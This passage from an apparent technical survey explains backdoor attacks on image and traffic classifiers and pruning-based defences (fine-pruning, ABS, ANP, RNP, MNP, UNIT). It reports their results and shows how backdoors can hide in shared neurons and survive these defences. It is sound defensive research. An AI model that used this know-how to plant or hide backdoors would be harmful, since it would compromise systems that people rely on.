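With more clean data, the results depend heavily on the attack. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) reran a set of defences on CIFAR-10 using BackdoorBench, a public toolkit whose standard setting gives the defender 5% of the training images. They counted a backdoor as cleared if attack success fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning cleared the small-patch backdoor in all 11 runs.

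Xu and colleagues got very different results with four other attacks, which used triggers such as a faint picture blended into the whole image. They tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD (a variant that uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher), and only 1 of 69 attempts cleared the backdoor. Fine-pruning made up 23 of these attempts, so it succeeded at most once. The 5% cutoff is strict, and some of the failures may have weakened the backdoor without clearing it. A trigger that covers the whole image does not always protect a backdoor, since the same three defences cleared WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, in 21 of 24 attempts.

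Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone removed the small-patch backdoor in 11 of 11 runs with BackdoorBench but in only 1 of 8 runs with their own setup, where the attack still succeeded 37% of the time on average. Fine-tuning can therefore sometimes remove a backdoor without any pruning, as it did in the 2018 face network.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), which describes the expanded toolkit, offers a partial explanation for such differences. As the poisoned share of the training data grew from 0.1% to 10%, attack success after fine-tuning or fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply, so a heavily poisoned network could be easier to repair than a moderately poisoned one.

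The paper examined one attack at two poisoning rates to see why. With 5% poisoning, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed its activations on triggered images. With 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, and the activations changed much more. In the gradient formulas above, this corresponds to the factor ∂L/∂s, which is close to zero when the network is confidently correct. Fine-tuning can thus fail to change a neuron because the neuron is silent or because the network makes almost no errors on the fine-tuning images. Only the first would be a reason to prune by activation.

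One result from Xu and colleagues counts against this explanation. They trained networks with the small-patch backdoor under two learning rate schedules, keeping everything else the same. One schedule lowered the learning rate gradually and the other never lowered it, which gave less accurate networks. If a poor fit to clean data made a backdoor easier to remove, the less accurate networks should have been easier to repair. But fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor from them in only 15 of 33 attempts, compared with 33 of 33 for the others. Whether fine-pruning works therefore depends on details of the attacker's training that a defender would not normally know.

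*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-pruning on object detectors, deleting between 10% and 90% of the neurons. No setting gave an acceptable balance between removing the backdoor and keeping the detector useful. Attack success fell below 50% in three of the detectors, but only after more than 50% to 70% of the neurons were deleted, and by then the detectors were failing.

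For attacks that make objects disappear, attack success rose as pruning continued, probably for the same reason as in the last row of the three-neuron table. A badly damaged detector misses objects whether or not they carry the trigger, and each miss counts as a successful attack. The 2018 traffic-sign network was also an object detector, but its clean accuracy rose after fine-pruning, so general damage cannot explain the fall in attack success there.

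A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some repaired networks quickly regain their backdoors, and that others keep a suppressed backdoor that an attacker can reactivate. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the original trigger mostly stopped working after two other defences, yet alternative triggers still succeeded on 63% to 87% of inputs. Fine-pruning may differ, because a deleted neuron cannot start responding again unless someone restores it. But the tests of fine-pruning described above measured success only with the original trigger, so they would not have detected a backdoor that survived in the remaining neurons.

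### The cost for a network without a backdoor

Most users who apply fine-pruning as a precaution will have a network that was never backdoored. To measure how much the defence harms such networks, Xu and colleagues trained a counterpart to each backdoored network, using the same settings but at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000, which was normally too few to create a working backdoor. They then applied the same defence to both networks.

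For the small-patch attack, fine-pruning lowered the backdoor-free twin's clean accuracy by 1.05 points. The reported figures imply that it raised the backdoored network's accuracy by about 0.2 points. The backdoored network started about 2 points below its twin, so it had more to gain from further training on clean data. A user who puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten would therefore expect to lose about 0.9 points on average. The loss also depends on how much clean data the user has. In another experiment from the same paper, it was 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.

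Apparent gains in accuracy can also come from a poorly trained network. Three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, including WaNet, never lower the learning rate during training, so their networks start with unusually low accuracy. Fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the WaNet twin by 1.68 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning rate schedule, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 0.86 points.

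The same thing may have happened in 2018, when fine-pruning raised the traffic-sign network's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 85.7%, which suggests that more training on clean data could still improve the network. Liu and colleagues had no matching network without a backdoor for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of removing the backdoor from the effect of extra training.

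## Do backdoors always sit in dormant neurons?

No, a backdoor with the same trigger can end up in neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs or in neurons that clean inputs activate, and ordinary training choices can determine which. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found this with the sunglasses backdoor that fine-pruning had removed completely in 2018. Garg had also worked on the 2017 and 2018 experiments, so this was partly a check on Garg's own earlier work.

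### The sunglasses backdoor, trained again

The 2018 experiments had used a single combination of training settings. Veldanda and Garg retrained the backdoored face network with other combinations, varying settings such as the learning rate, the number of images per training step, the starting weights and the rule for updating them. Some of the resulting networks did not follow the pattern found in 2018.

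For one such network, Veldanda and Garg plotted the average activation of each neuron in the last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the convolutional layers before it. The neurons that responded to the sunglasses also responded to clean faces, and fine-pruning no longer removed the backdoor.

Nobody had modified this attack to resist pruning, so the result shows that ordinary training can put a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that would break the pattern and didn't report how many combinations preserved it.

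### Nine backdoors against fine-pruning

Veldanda and Garg also ran fine-pruning against nine kinds of backdoor, after searching for the training settings that made the attacks most effective.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern, with training labels left unchanged | 100% | 14.7% |
| Photographic filter over a traffic sign | 90.1% | 45.5% |
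| Pattern on a handwritten digit | 95.9% | 57.4% |
| Lipstick | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 96.0% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Post-it note on a traffic sign | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses, all leading to one person | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 45.0%, 64.7%, 94.9% |
| Lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses, each leading to a different person | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 52.4%, 82.3%, 0% |

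Only the noise-pattern backdoor fell below 20%, a limit that Veldanda and Garg called generous. Fine-tuning may have contributed more to that success than pruning did. The network's clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 99.1%, so it was initially making many errors on clean data, and errors give the weights a gradient. In the other eight networks, clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

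The last two rows are the most puzzling. When each trigger led to a different person, fine-pruning removed the sunglasses backdoor completely but left the lipstick and eyebrow backdoors in the same network working on 52% and 82% of triggered faces. When all three triggers led to the same person, the sunglasses backdoor survived best. So the trigger alone can't determine where a network stores its response. What else the network learns at the same time seems to matter too.

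A backdoor can survive fine-pruning even if it is in neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. For example, fine-tuning can fail because the network is already confident on clean data. Veldanda and Garg published activations only for the sunglasses network, so the other rows show that the defence failed but not why.

### A network that inspects traffic

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues had already investigated more thoroughly why pruning fails in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019). An intrusion detection system sorts network traffic into attacks and ordinary activity. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with five layers of 512 neurons separately on two public datasets of over two million connections each. The trigger was a small irregularity in a value that is almost always constant in ordinary traffic. It made the network classify attacks as ordinary traffic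 at least 99.8% of the time.

Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active neurons in all layers, then only in the last layer, then only in the first. None of these attempts removed the backdoor, and accuracy on clean inputs fell once they had pruned too many neurons.

They then tested three possible reasons for the failure, but pruning still failed each time. An average can hide a neuron that fires rarely but strongly, so they ranked neurons by how often each one fired instead. They also checked whether the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. Finally, because attacks were rare in the data, they reversed the backdoor so that it made ordinary traffic look like an attack.

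Next, Bachl and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If pruning worked as intended, the neurons it deleted early would have high correlations and those it deleted late would have low ones. They found no such order. Many correlations lay between 0 and 1, and they concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

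The missing order is good evidence that ranking by activation did not find the backdoor. The conclusion about shared neurons is weaker, because a neuron can have an intermediate correlation without serving both tasks. Suppose half of the inputs carry the trigger, and a neuron outputs 0 on every clean input, 1 on half of the triggered inputs and 3 on the rest. It responds only to the trigger, but its correlation with the trigger is about 0.82. A neuron that detects attacks could also correlate with the trigger because the triggered connections were attacks. Correlation shows when a neuron is active, but finding out what depends on the neuron requires deleting or changing it.

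Fine-tuning did little better, weakening the backdoor only slightly after more passes through the data than the original training took. Bachl and colleagues also tried many ways of pruning before fine-tuning, but only pruning part of the first layer visibly weakened the backdoor. They suspected that this worked because their trigger was so simple, and doubted that it would work in general.

The idea behind pruning worked much better on random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the tree's answer. Bachl and colleagues deleted the leaves that clean data used least. On one dataset, the backdoor almost disappeared while accuracy stayed above 99%, even with 90% of the leaves gone.

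On the other dataset, about 30% of the backdoor remained. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary connections that happened to share the trigger's irregularity. This dataset had 965 of them and the first had only 7, so some of the leaves the backdoor used were not dormant.

In a decision tree, each input reaches only one leaf. If only triggered inputs reach a leaf, deleting it does not change the answer for any clean input. In a layer of a neural network, many neurons contribute to each answer and one neuron can contribute to many answers, so nothing in training pushes the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs don't use.

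### Do unchanged labels make the difference?

The noise-pattern backdoor in Veldanda and Garg's table was a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Poisoning* that such attacks leave no dormant neurons to prune.

Riaño and colleagues studied spiking networks, in which a neuron accumulates input over time and emits a pulse, or spike, when the total crosses a threshold. A low firing rate is the counterpart of a low average activation. They measured firing rates on 2,000 clean recordings, then deleted neurons, starting with those that fired least, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. They did this for two network designs on three datasets, training each combination three times.

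Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so those drops may be largely chance. Riaño and colleagues left out the fine-tuning stage, so they tested pruning alone.

Riaño and colleagues argue that a clean-label attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. But an attacker who supplies mislabelled examples doesn't touch the weights either. A better argument might be that each poisoned example contains both the trigger and the ordinary features of its class, so training can attach the trigger to neurons that already detect those features. Riaño and colleagues didn't measure how much the neurons used for the trigger and for clean examples overlapped, or run the same test with changed labels.

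Other results don't support a simple rule about labels. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), which used spiking networks and changed labels, pruning alone also left attack success high, while fine-tuning on clean data lowered it. There is some doubt about the pruning test, though, because one passage describes the defence as deleting the neurons with the highest activation, whereas Liu and colleagues deleted those with the lowest. If the experiment followed that order, one would expect pruning to reduce clean accuracy and have little effect on the backdoor.

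Clean-label backdoors in ordinary image networks were not especially resistant to fine-pruning. In the CIFAR-10 tests from *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, the two attacks it classes as clean-label still worked on 36% and 24% of triggered images after fine-pruning, compared with an average of 60% across all ten attacks. On the paper's ImageNet subset, however, the success rate of the one clean-label attack fell only from 90% to 85%. In Veldanda and Garg's experiments, the clean-label backdoor was the only one whose success rate fell below 20% after fine-pruning.

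### Sorting filters by what depends on them

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* tests more directly whether a neuron serves the backdoor, the ordinary task or both. It deletes one filter at a time and measures the effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. A filter is all the weights that produce one output channel, so deleting one is the same as deleting a neuron in Liu and colleagues' sense.

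For filter j, the clean loss change (CLC) and the backdoor loss change (BLC) are

CLC(j) = E[L(F₋ⱼ(x), y)] − E[L(F(x), y)]

BLC(j) = E[L(F₋ⱼ(x̃), ỹ)] − E[L(F(x̃), ỹ)]

Here F is the network, F₋ⱼ is the same network without filter j, L is the loss, and E is an average over test inputs. A clean input x has the correct label y, and its triggered version x̃ has the attacker's target label ỹ. The ordinary task depends on filters with a large CLC, and the backdoor depends on filters with a large BLC.

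With a threshold for each measure, the filters fall into four kinds:

- Backdoor filters have a large BLC and a small CLC.
- Clean filters have a large CLC and a small BLC.
- Hybrid filters have a large BLC and a large CLC.
- Redundant filters have a small BLC and a small CLC.

The paper plots both measures for filters in early and late layers of ResNet18, a common image network, after each of six ordinary attacks. Some filters had positive values on both, meaning that removing them lowered clean accuracy and weakened the backdoor.

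A filter can have positive values on both measures without having learned anything about the trigger. For example, a filter in an early layer might detect edges that every later computation depends on, so deleting it would damage the network's answers to both clean and triggered images.

Deleting filters one at a time can also miss duplicates. Suppose the three-neuron network had two copies of the trigger neuron h2, each with an outgoing weight of −5 instead of −10. Deleting either copy would leave the score of the triggered input (0.9, 1) at −3.4, which is still class B, so each copy would look nearly redundant even though deleting both would remove the backdoor.

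A neuron that outputs zero on every clean test input has a CLC of zero, so it can only be a backdoor or a redundant neuron. But a backdoor neuron can also be active on clean inputs without affecting the answers to them. Pruning by activation would reach that neuron late, even though deleting it wouldn't change those answers. The activation plot for the retrained sunglasses network can't show whether its backdoor neurons were of this kind or hybrid.

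### Switching a neuron off, or driving it harder

Liu and colleagues noted that a trigger can work through neurons that clean inputs also use, by suppressing them or making them fire more strongly. For example, in the earlier version of the small network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the trigger switches h1 off.

To get the opposite effect, let h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), delete h2, and suppose the attacker wants class A. On clean inputs, h1 still outputs x1, which lies between 0 and 1, and the score is still 4·x1 − 2. When x2 is 1, h1 outputs between 1 and 2, so the score is at least 2 and the network assigns every triggered input to class A. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate are both 100%. The neuron is active on both clean and triggered inputs, and the trigger only makes its output larger.

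The two loss changes classify these neurons differently. The table uses the standard two-class loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−s)) if the wanted answer is A and ln(1 + e^s) if it is B, where s is the score. The clean inputs are (0.3, 0) in class B and (0.9, 0) in class A. The triggered input is (0.9, 1) if the attacker wants B and (0.3, 1) if the attacker wants A.

| Deleted neuron | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change | Kind |
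|---|---|---|---|
| h1 in the original network | 0.85 | 0.00 | clean |
| h2 in the original network | 0 | 1.78 | backdoor |
| h3 in the original network | 0 | 0 | redundant |
| h1 when the trigger drives it harder | 0.85 | 2.09 | hybrid |
| h1 when the trigger suppresses it | 0.85 | 0 | clean |

In the last row, the backdoor loss fails to identify h1, even though the whole backdoor works through it. The trigger works by switching h1 off, and deleting h1 switches it off permanently, so the backdoor loss does not rise and h1 counts as a clean neuron. Pruning by activation does no better in either shared version, because h1 is the most active neuron and is pruned last. Deleting it sends every input to class B, which cuts clean accuracy to 50%.

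In a network with more than two classes, suppressing the evidence for the right answer doesn't determine which wrong answer the network gives, so an attacker who wants a specific answer also needs something that favours it. An untargeted backdoor doesn't have this problem. The random-answer traffic-sign network from 2017 was untargeted, and its trigger may have suppressed some neurons.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure, the trigger-activated change. This is a neuron's activation on a triggered input minus its activation on the same input without the trigger, averaged over many inputs. A neuron can score highly without being dormant on clean inputs. The trigger neuron h2 in the original network and the h1 that the trigger drives harder both have a change of 1, although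 only h2 is silent on clean inputs.

Iwahana and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to excessive activation of certain neurons. They also write that the neurons that existing methods select, including fine-pruning, often match trigger-activated change poorly. But excessive activation can't explain backdoors that work by suppressing a neuron. When the trigger suppresses h1, the neuron's trigger-activated change is −x1, or −0.5 on average, so a search for large positive changes would miss it. A defender can't compute trigger-activated change without triggered inputs, so defences have to estimate it or look for other signs.

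A trigger can also depend on a combination of neurons that are each active on some clean inputs. Veldanda and Garg's backdoor with a yellow triangle and a red square responds only when both shapes are present. Suppose one neuron detects yellow shapes, another detects red shapes, and each lowers the score of the correct class by 4 when it fires. If the correct class leads by 5, it takes both shapes to change the answer. Both neurons would fire on many clean images. Veldanda and Garg did not check whether their network worked this way, but it would explain why fine-pruning only reduced attack success from 99.9% to 99.6%.

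### Can fine-tuning repair a shared neuron?

Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a trainer who expects pruning can make the clean task and the backdoor share neurons. Fine-pruning still cut the attack success of such backdoors to 0% for faces and spoken digits, and to 36.6% for traffic signs.

They credited fine-tuning. Clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so the neurons receive a gradient and their weights change. If this explanation is right and pruning removes only neurons that the backdoor does not use, fine-tuning alone should work about as well as the full defence. It matched the full defence for faces, reducing attack success to 0%, and came close for traffic signs, at 41.9%. But for spoken digits, fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52.0%, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero. Pruning must have helped in that network in a way the explanation leaves out.

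Fine-tuning on clean data can also leave a backdoor in an active neuron, because the weight that the backdoor depends on may get no gradient. In the network where the trigger suppresses h1, that weight is the −1 on x2. By the formula in the previous section, its gradient is proportional to x2, which is 0 on clean inputs. Fine-tuning can therefore change h1's other parameters, but only weight decay can change this one.

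Changing the other weights helps less here than it did when the trigger had its own neuron. In the original network, multiplying the weight on h1 and the final constant by seven returned the input (0.9, 1) to class A. Here the same change lowers the input's score from −2 to −14. To return this input to class A while keeping clean answers correct, fine-tuning would have to make the weight on x1 more than 2.5 times as large and adjust the final constant.

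In real images of clean faces, the pixels that sunglasses would cover are rarely all zero, so the weights that detect the trigger do receive some gradient. But that gradient comes only from errors on clean images, so it weakens the backdoor only if correcting those errors happens to change the response to the trigger. This would be consistent with the very different results for the sunglasses backdoor. Fine-pruning removed it in 2018 even when the neurons were shared, but in 2020 it still worked on 96% of triggered faces.

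## What other signs of a backdoor neuron show up on clean inputs?

Ranking neurons by how inactive they are on clean inputs can only find a backdoor in neurons that stay quiet on those inputs. Later defences look for other signs, and they also need no triggered inputs. They force neurons to fire, make the network forget its ordinary task, compare the size of a neuron's weights with its usefulness, or measure how high its activation normally goes. Most of the tests below use CIFAR-10 and a version of ResNet18.

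### Forcing one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation, or *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), is modeled on experiments in which scientists apply a current to a neuron and watch how the person or animal responds. The auditor runs a clean image through the network, overwrites one neuron's activation with a range of values, and records how the score of each class changes. The auditor doesn't need an input that produces those values. A neuron is suspect if some value strongly raises the score of one particular class whatever the image shows.

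In the three-neuron network, this test flags the trigger neuron, h2, because setting it to 1 lowers the score by 10 and sends every clean input to class B. But the test also flags h1 and h3, because setting either one to 1 sends every clean input to class A.

The stimulation test can also flag a harmless neuron that detects a strong feature of one class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, so ABS has another stage. The auditor uses the stimulation results to search for an input pattern that makes the network classify images of other classes as the suspect class, and reports a backdoor only if such a pattern works consistently. In the small network, the search rules out h3 because no permitted input activates it. It finds x2 = 1 for h2 and x1 = 1 for h1. Ordinary class A inputs also have x1 = 1, so the auditor still has to judge whether a pattern is a trigger or a normal feature.

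Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. With one clean image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most settings. They compared it with Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that searches for an unusually small pattern that sends every image to one class, without examining individual neurons. On CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class. ABS only detects backdoors and doesn't repair the network, so there is no clean accuracy after repair to report.

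The method assumes that stimulating a single neuron can raise the model's output for the target class. Liu, Lee and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might break this assumption. Testing groups of neurons would take little new code but a far larger search, since the 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18 form about 11.6 million pairs.

The earlier example of a yellow triangle and a red square shows how the assumption could fail, because neither detector changes the answer on its own at its usual firing level. An auditor would have to raise either detector's firing more than a quarter above that level to change the answer, and many ordinary feature detectors would also change the answer if raised far enough.

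### Perturbing every neuron at once

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes changing all of a network's neurons at once by small amounts. Each neuron's input weights are multiplied by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε and are chosen to cause the most errors on clean images. At the same ε, two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, and most of the backdoored networks' wrong answers were the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger.

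Their explanation is that the perturbation wakes dormant backdoor neurons. Let u be the weighted sum that a neuron receives from a clean input, and b its bias. The largest value that a perturbation can give it before the ReLU is

u + b + ε(|u| + |b|)

A silent neuron can start to fire only if a perturbation can raise its pre-activation above zero. In the three-neuron network, h3 has u = 1 and b = −1.5 on the clean input (1, 0), so its pre-activation is −0.5. With ε = 0.4, a perturbation can raise this to 0.5, and the neuron fires.

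The trigger neuron h2, by contrast, has u = 0 and b = −1 on clean inputs, so perturbation can raise its input to at most −0.6, and it stays inactive for any ε below 1. Perturbation can thus activate a neuron that receives both positive and negative input on clean data, but not one that receives no positive input. In a deep network, perturbing earlier layers might supply that input. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input and then applies a learned scale and shift. Wu and Wang perturb the scale and shift because the normalisation could cancel changes to the weights and bias.

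Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this sensitivity into a defence. The defender gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its input weights, and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here L is the error on clean images, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and α sets the balance between ordinary error and error under the worst perturbation. A neuron gets a small mask if perturbing it raises the error a lot and the network still works well without it. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set), ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. After 2,000 rounds they deleted every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and did no fine-tuning.

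| Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.97%, 0.45% | 93.73%, 90.20% |
| Picture blended into the whole image | 100%, 0.46% | 94.82%, 93.44% |
| Different trigger for each image | 98.49%, 0.88% | 93.89%, 92.62% |
| Clean-label attack | 99.94%, 3.98% | 93.78%, 92.67% |

After fine-pruning, the average attack success rate across the six attacks in this comparison was about 21%, compared with about 1% after ANP. Fine-pruning also lowered clean accuracy slightly more, by 2.0 points compared with 1.5.

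When Wu and Wang removed the perturbation from the objective, no mask came close to zero, which makes sense because deleting a neuron that does nothing on clean images doesn't reduce clean error. Too much perturbation also weakened the defence. With ε = 0.4, increasing the number of steps used to find the worst perturbation from 1 to 10 raised the success of the blended-image backdoor after the defence from 0.46% to 31.34%, because so many neurons had become sensitive that the method could no longer pick out the backdoor neurons.

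### Making the network forget its ordinary task

Clean images can also train a network backwards. If the defender changes the weights to increase the error on clean images, the ordinary task should suffer most, and whatever survives may belong to the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, built a defence (RNP) on this idea:

1. Change all the weights to increase the error on 500 clean images, and stop when accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% for ten classes.
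2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Adjust only the multipliers to reduce the error on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and delete the neurons with the lowest multipliers, continuing until clean accuracy drops too far.

After step 1, the damaged network tends to classify every clean image as the attacker's target class, which also reveals that class to the defender. Li and colleagues argue that in step 2 the network reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost ordinary features, which drives their multipliers towards zero. It is odd to call a neuron reused when its multiplier goes to zero. A simpler reading is that the intact backdoor neurons now push clean images towards the target class, and lowering their multipliers quickly reduces the error.

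Without step 1, the multipliers did not weaken the backdoor. When step 2 adjusted individual weights instead of whole neurons, it mostly reversed step 1 and left the backdoor in place.

On CIFAR-10, RNP lowered the small-patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.20% by deleting 41 neurons, while clean accuracy fell from 93.40% to 92.22%. Its clearest advantage over ANP was on an attack designed to make the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. ANP left this attack with a 74.75% success rate and cut clean accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%, while RNP reduced the success rate to 1.80% and left clean accuracy at 90.93%. Against an attack with a different trigger for each image, the success rate was 15.24% after RNP, compared with 9.20% after ANP.

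RNP deleted between 28 and 155 neurons, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor, but even 28 is many more than the single neuron that ABS relies on. These counts don't refute ABS's assumption, though, because RNP may delete harmless neurons along with the backdoor ones, and a backdoor that uses 40 neurons may still be triggered when an auditor strongly activates one of them.

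Li and colleagues report that RNP works poorly when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and that it lowers accuracy too much on small, efficient networks. For some attacks, increasing the clean set from 500 images to 5,000 reduced accuracy after the defence from nearly 90% to under 30%. The researchers suspect that triggers covering the whole image resemble ordinary features, so RNP deletes clean neurons by mistake.

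Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, measured how far each neuron's weights move during the forgetting step. Their neuron weight change (NWC) for neuron k is

NWC(k) = Σ_i |θ'_ki − θ_ki|

where θ_ki is the neuron's i-th weight before the step and θ'_ki is the same weight afterwards. They compared this with the weight changes that occur when the network unlearns triggered images, which a defender couldn't do. In four backdoored networks, the neurons that moved most in one case also tended to move most in the other.

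In the last convolutional layer, neurons with a large weight change tended to be highly active on both clean and triggered images, with higher activations on the triggered ones. NWC therefore tends to select neurons from the opposite end of fine-pruning's ranking. Lin and colleagues also describe neurons in backdoored networks as more "active" than those in honest ones, but they mean that the error has larger gradients with respect to the neurons' weights.

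The defence selects the 15% of neurons with the largest NWC, pools their weights, and sets the 70% that changed most to zero. It then fine-tunes the network to repair clean accuracy, with a penalty on large gradients to keep the backdoor from returning. After the weights were set to zero, the blended-image backdoor had a success rate of 0%, but clean accuracy was only 82.72%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images raised accuracy to 91.40% but partly restored the backdoor, with attack success rising to 6.39%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy was 91.61% and attack success was 2.61%.

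With 2,500 clean images, the full defence reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%. The defence was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data. Lin and colleagues think this low poisoning rate makes the weight changes of backdoor neurons harder to see.

### Weights too large for their usefulness

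Weight decay usually shrinks the weights of neurons that do little for the network. Judged on clean inputs alone, a backdoor neuron is an exception, because its weights stay large even though deleting it barely lowers accuracy. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* compares the size of each filter's weights with how much the loss on clean inputs changes when the filter is deleted. In the paper's plots, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same loss change.

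The defence (MNP) needs 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and has three parts:

- Clean suppression increases the error on clean images while shrinking the weights. Clean neurons shrink faster than backdoor ones.
- A weight penalty then gives each filter j a mask m_j between 0 and 1 and minimises L + λ Σ_j m_j‖w_j‖, where L is the clean error, ‖w_j‖ is the size of the filter's weights and λ is a small constant. Large filters that clean images don't need lose their masks soonest.
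- Clean preserving works on the original network, with masks between 1 and 2. It raises the masks of filters that matter for clean accuracy.

The defender adds each filter's two masks and deletes the filters with the lowest totals. The main tests used a cutoff at which MNP deleted 30 filters from each network.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
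|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100%, 0.47% | 92.43%, 92.11% |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 98.81%, 3.64% | 92.12%, 91.75% |
| Trigger trained together with the network (LIRA) | 97.78%, 9.72% | 91.20%, 89.29% |
| Change of visual style (DFST) | 100%, 20.40% | 95.50%, 94.79% |

The weight penalty alone was enough for the first two attacks. The paper suggests that LIRA and DFST can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which makes them hard to tell apart from redundant filters, so it adds clean suppression.

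MNP assumes that the network's trainer used weight decay or something similar, which a user who downloads finished weights can't easily check. The method was also weaker when few examples were poisoned. With 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, the small-patch backdoor still worked on 3.26% of triggered images after the defence, and clean accuracy fell from 92.47% to 88.29%.

### Activations outside the usual range

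A neuron that serves both tasks may be identifiable by how strongly it fires when the trigger is present. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that triggers greatly increased the largest activations in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier. Its defence deletes neurons whose activations exceed a cutoff, which starts at 32.3, the largest value any clean image produced, and gradually decreases.

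A neuron's value before the activation function can contain information that is missing from its output. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using these values to find backdoor neurons. In the three-neuron network, h2 and h3 both output zero on every clean input, but the input to h2's activation function is always exactly −1, while h3's ranges from −1.5 to −0.5. This difference distinguishes the two neurons but doesn't prove that either has a backdoor.

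*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with 11 different backdoors and found that the neurons contributing most to the answers on triggered images had much higher activations on those images than on clean ones. Its defence keeps every neuron but gives each one its own ceiling σ, and replaces any larger activation with σ.

Each neuron's ceiling starts at the neuron's average activation on clean images plus four standard deviations. An optimiser then lowers the ceilings while also minimising error on clean data. The weight on lowering the ceilings halves if accuracy on held-back clean data has fallen by more than 2 points, and doubles otherwise. After about 50 rounds, the defender keeps the lowest set of ceilings that stayed within the 2-point limit.

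Separate ceilings are important because neurons differ in how much they contribute to the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues tried using the same rule for every neuron, setting each ceiling a fixed number of standard deviations above the neuron's average. Against the visual-style attack, a loose version of this rule left attack success at 20% with 90% accuracy, while a strict version reduced attack success to 4% but cut accuracy to 40%. UNIT reached 4.0% attack success with 91.6% accuracy.

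With 2,500 clean images, UNIT lowered the average success rate of 14 attacks from 98.39% to 3.20%, and clean accuracy from 94.26% to 91.77%. The hardest attack to defend against trains the network to represent clean and triggered images similarly. It still worked on 15.03% of triggered images, down from 82.80%, and on 58.57% when UNIT had only 50 clean images.

UNIT was also weak against two newer clean-label attacks, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to very small differences between clean and triggered activations. It reduced accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.8 points on six networks without backdoors, so limiting the loss to 2 points on the held-back images doesn't guarantee the same limit on new ones.

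### Silent neurons, shared neurons

The small network shows which kinds of backdoor neuron these methods could find. In the original version, the trigger neuron h2 outputs zero on every clean input. The two shared versions have no h2, and h1 is either ReLU(x1 + x2), which the trigger raises, or ReLU(x1 − x2), which the trigger lowers.

| Method | Silent trigger neuron | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
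| ABS | flagged, and the search finds the trigger | flagged if the trigger drives it harder |
| ANP | missed | missed |
| RNP | missed | missed |
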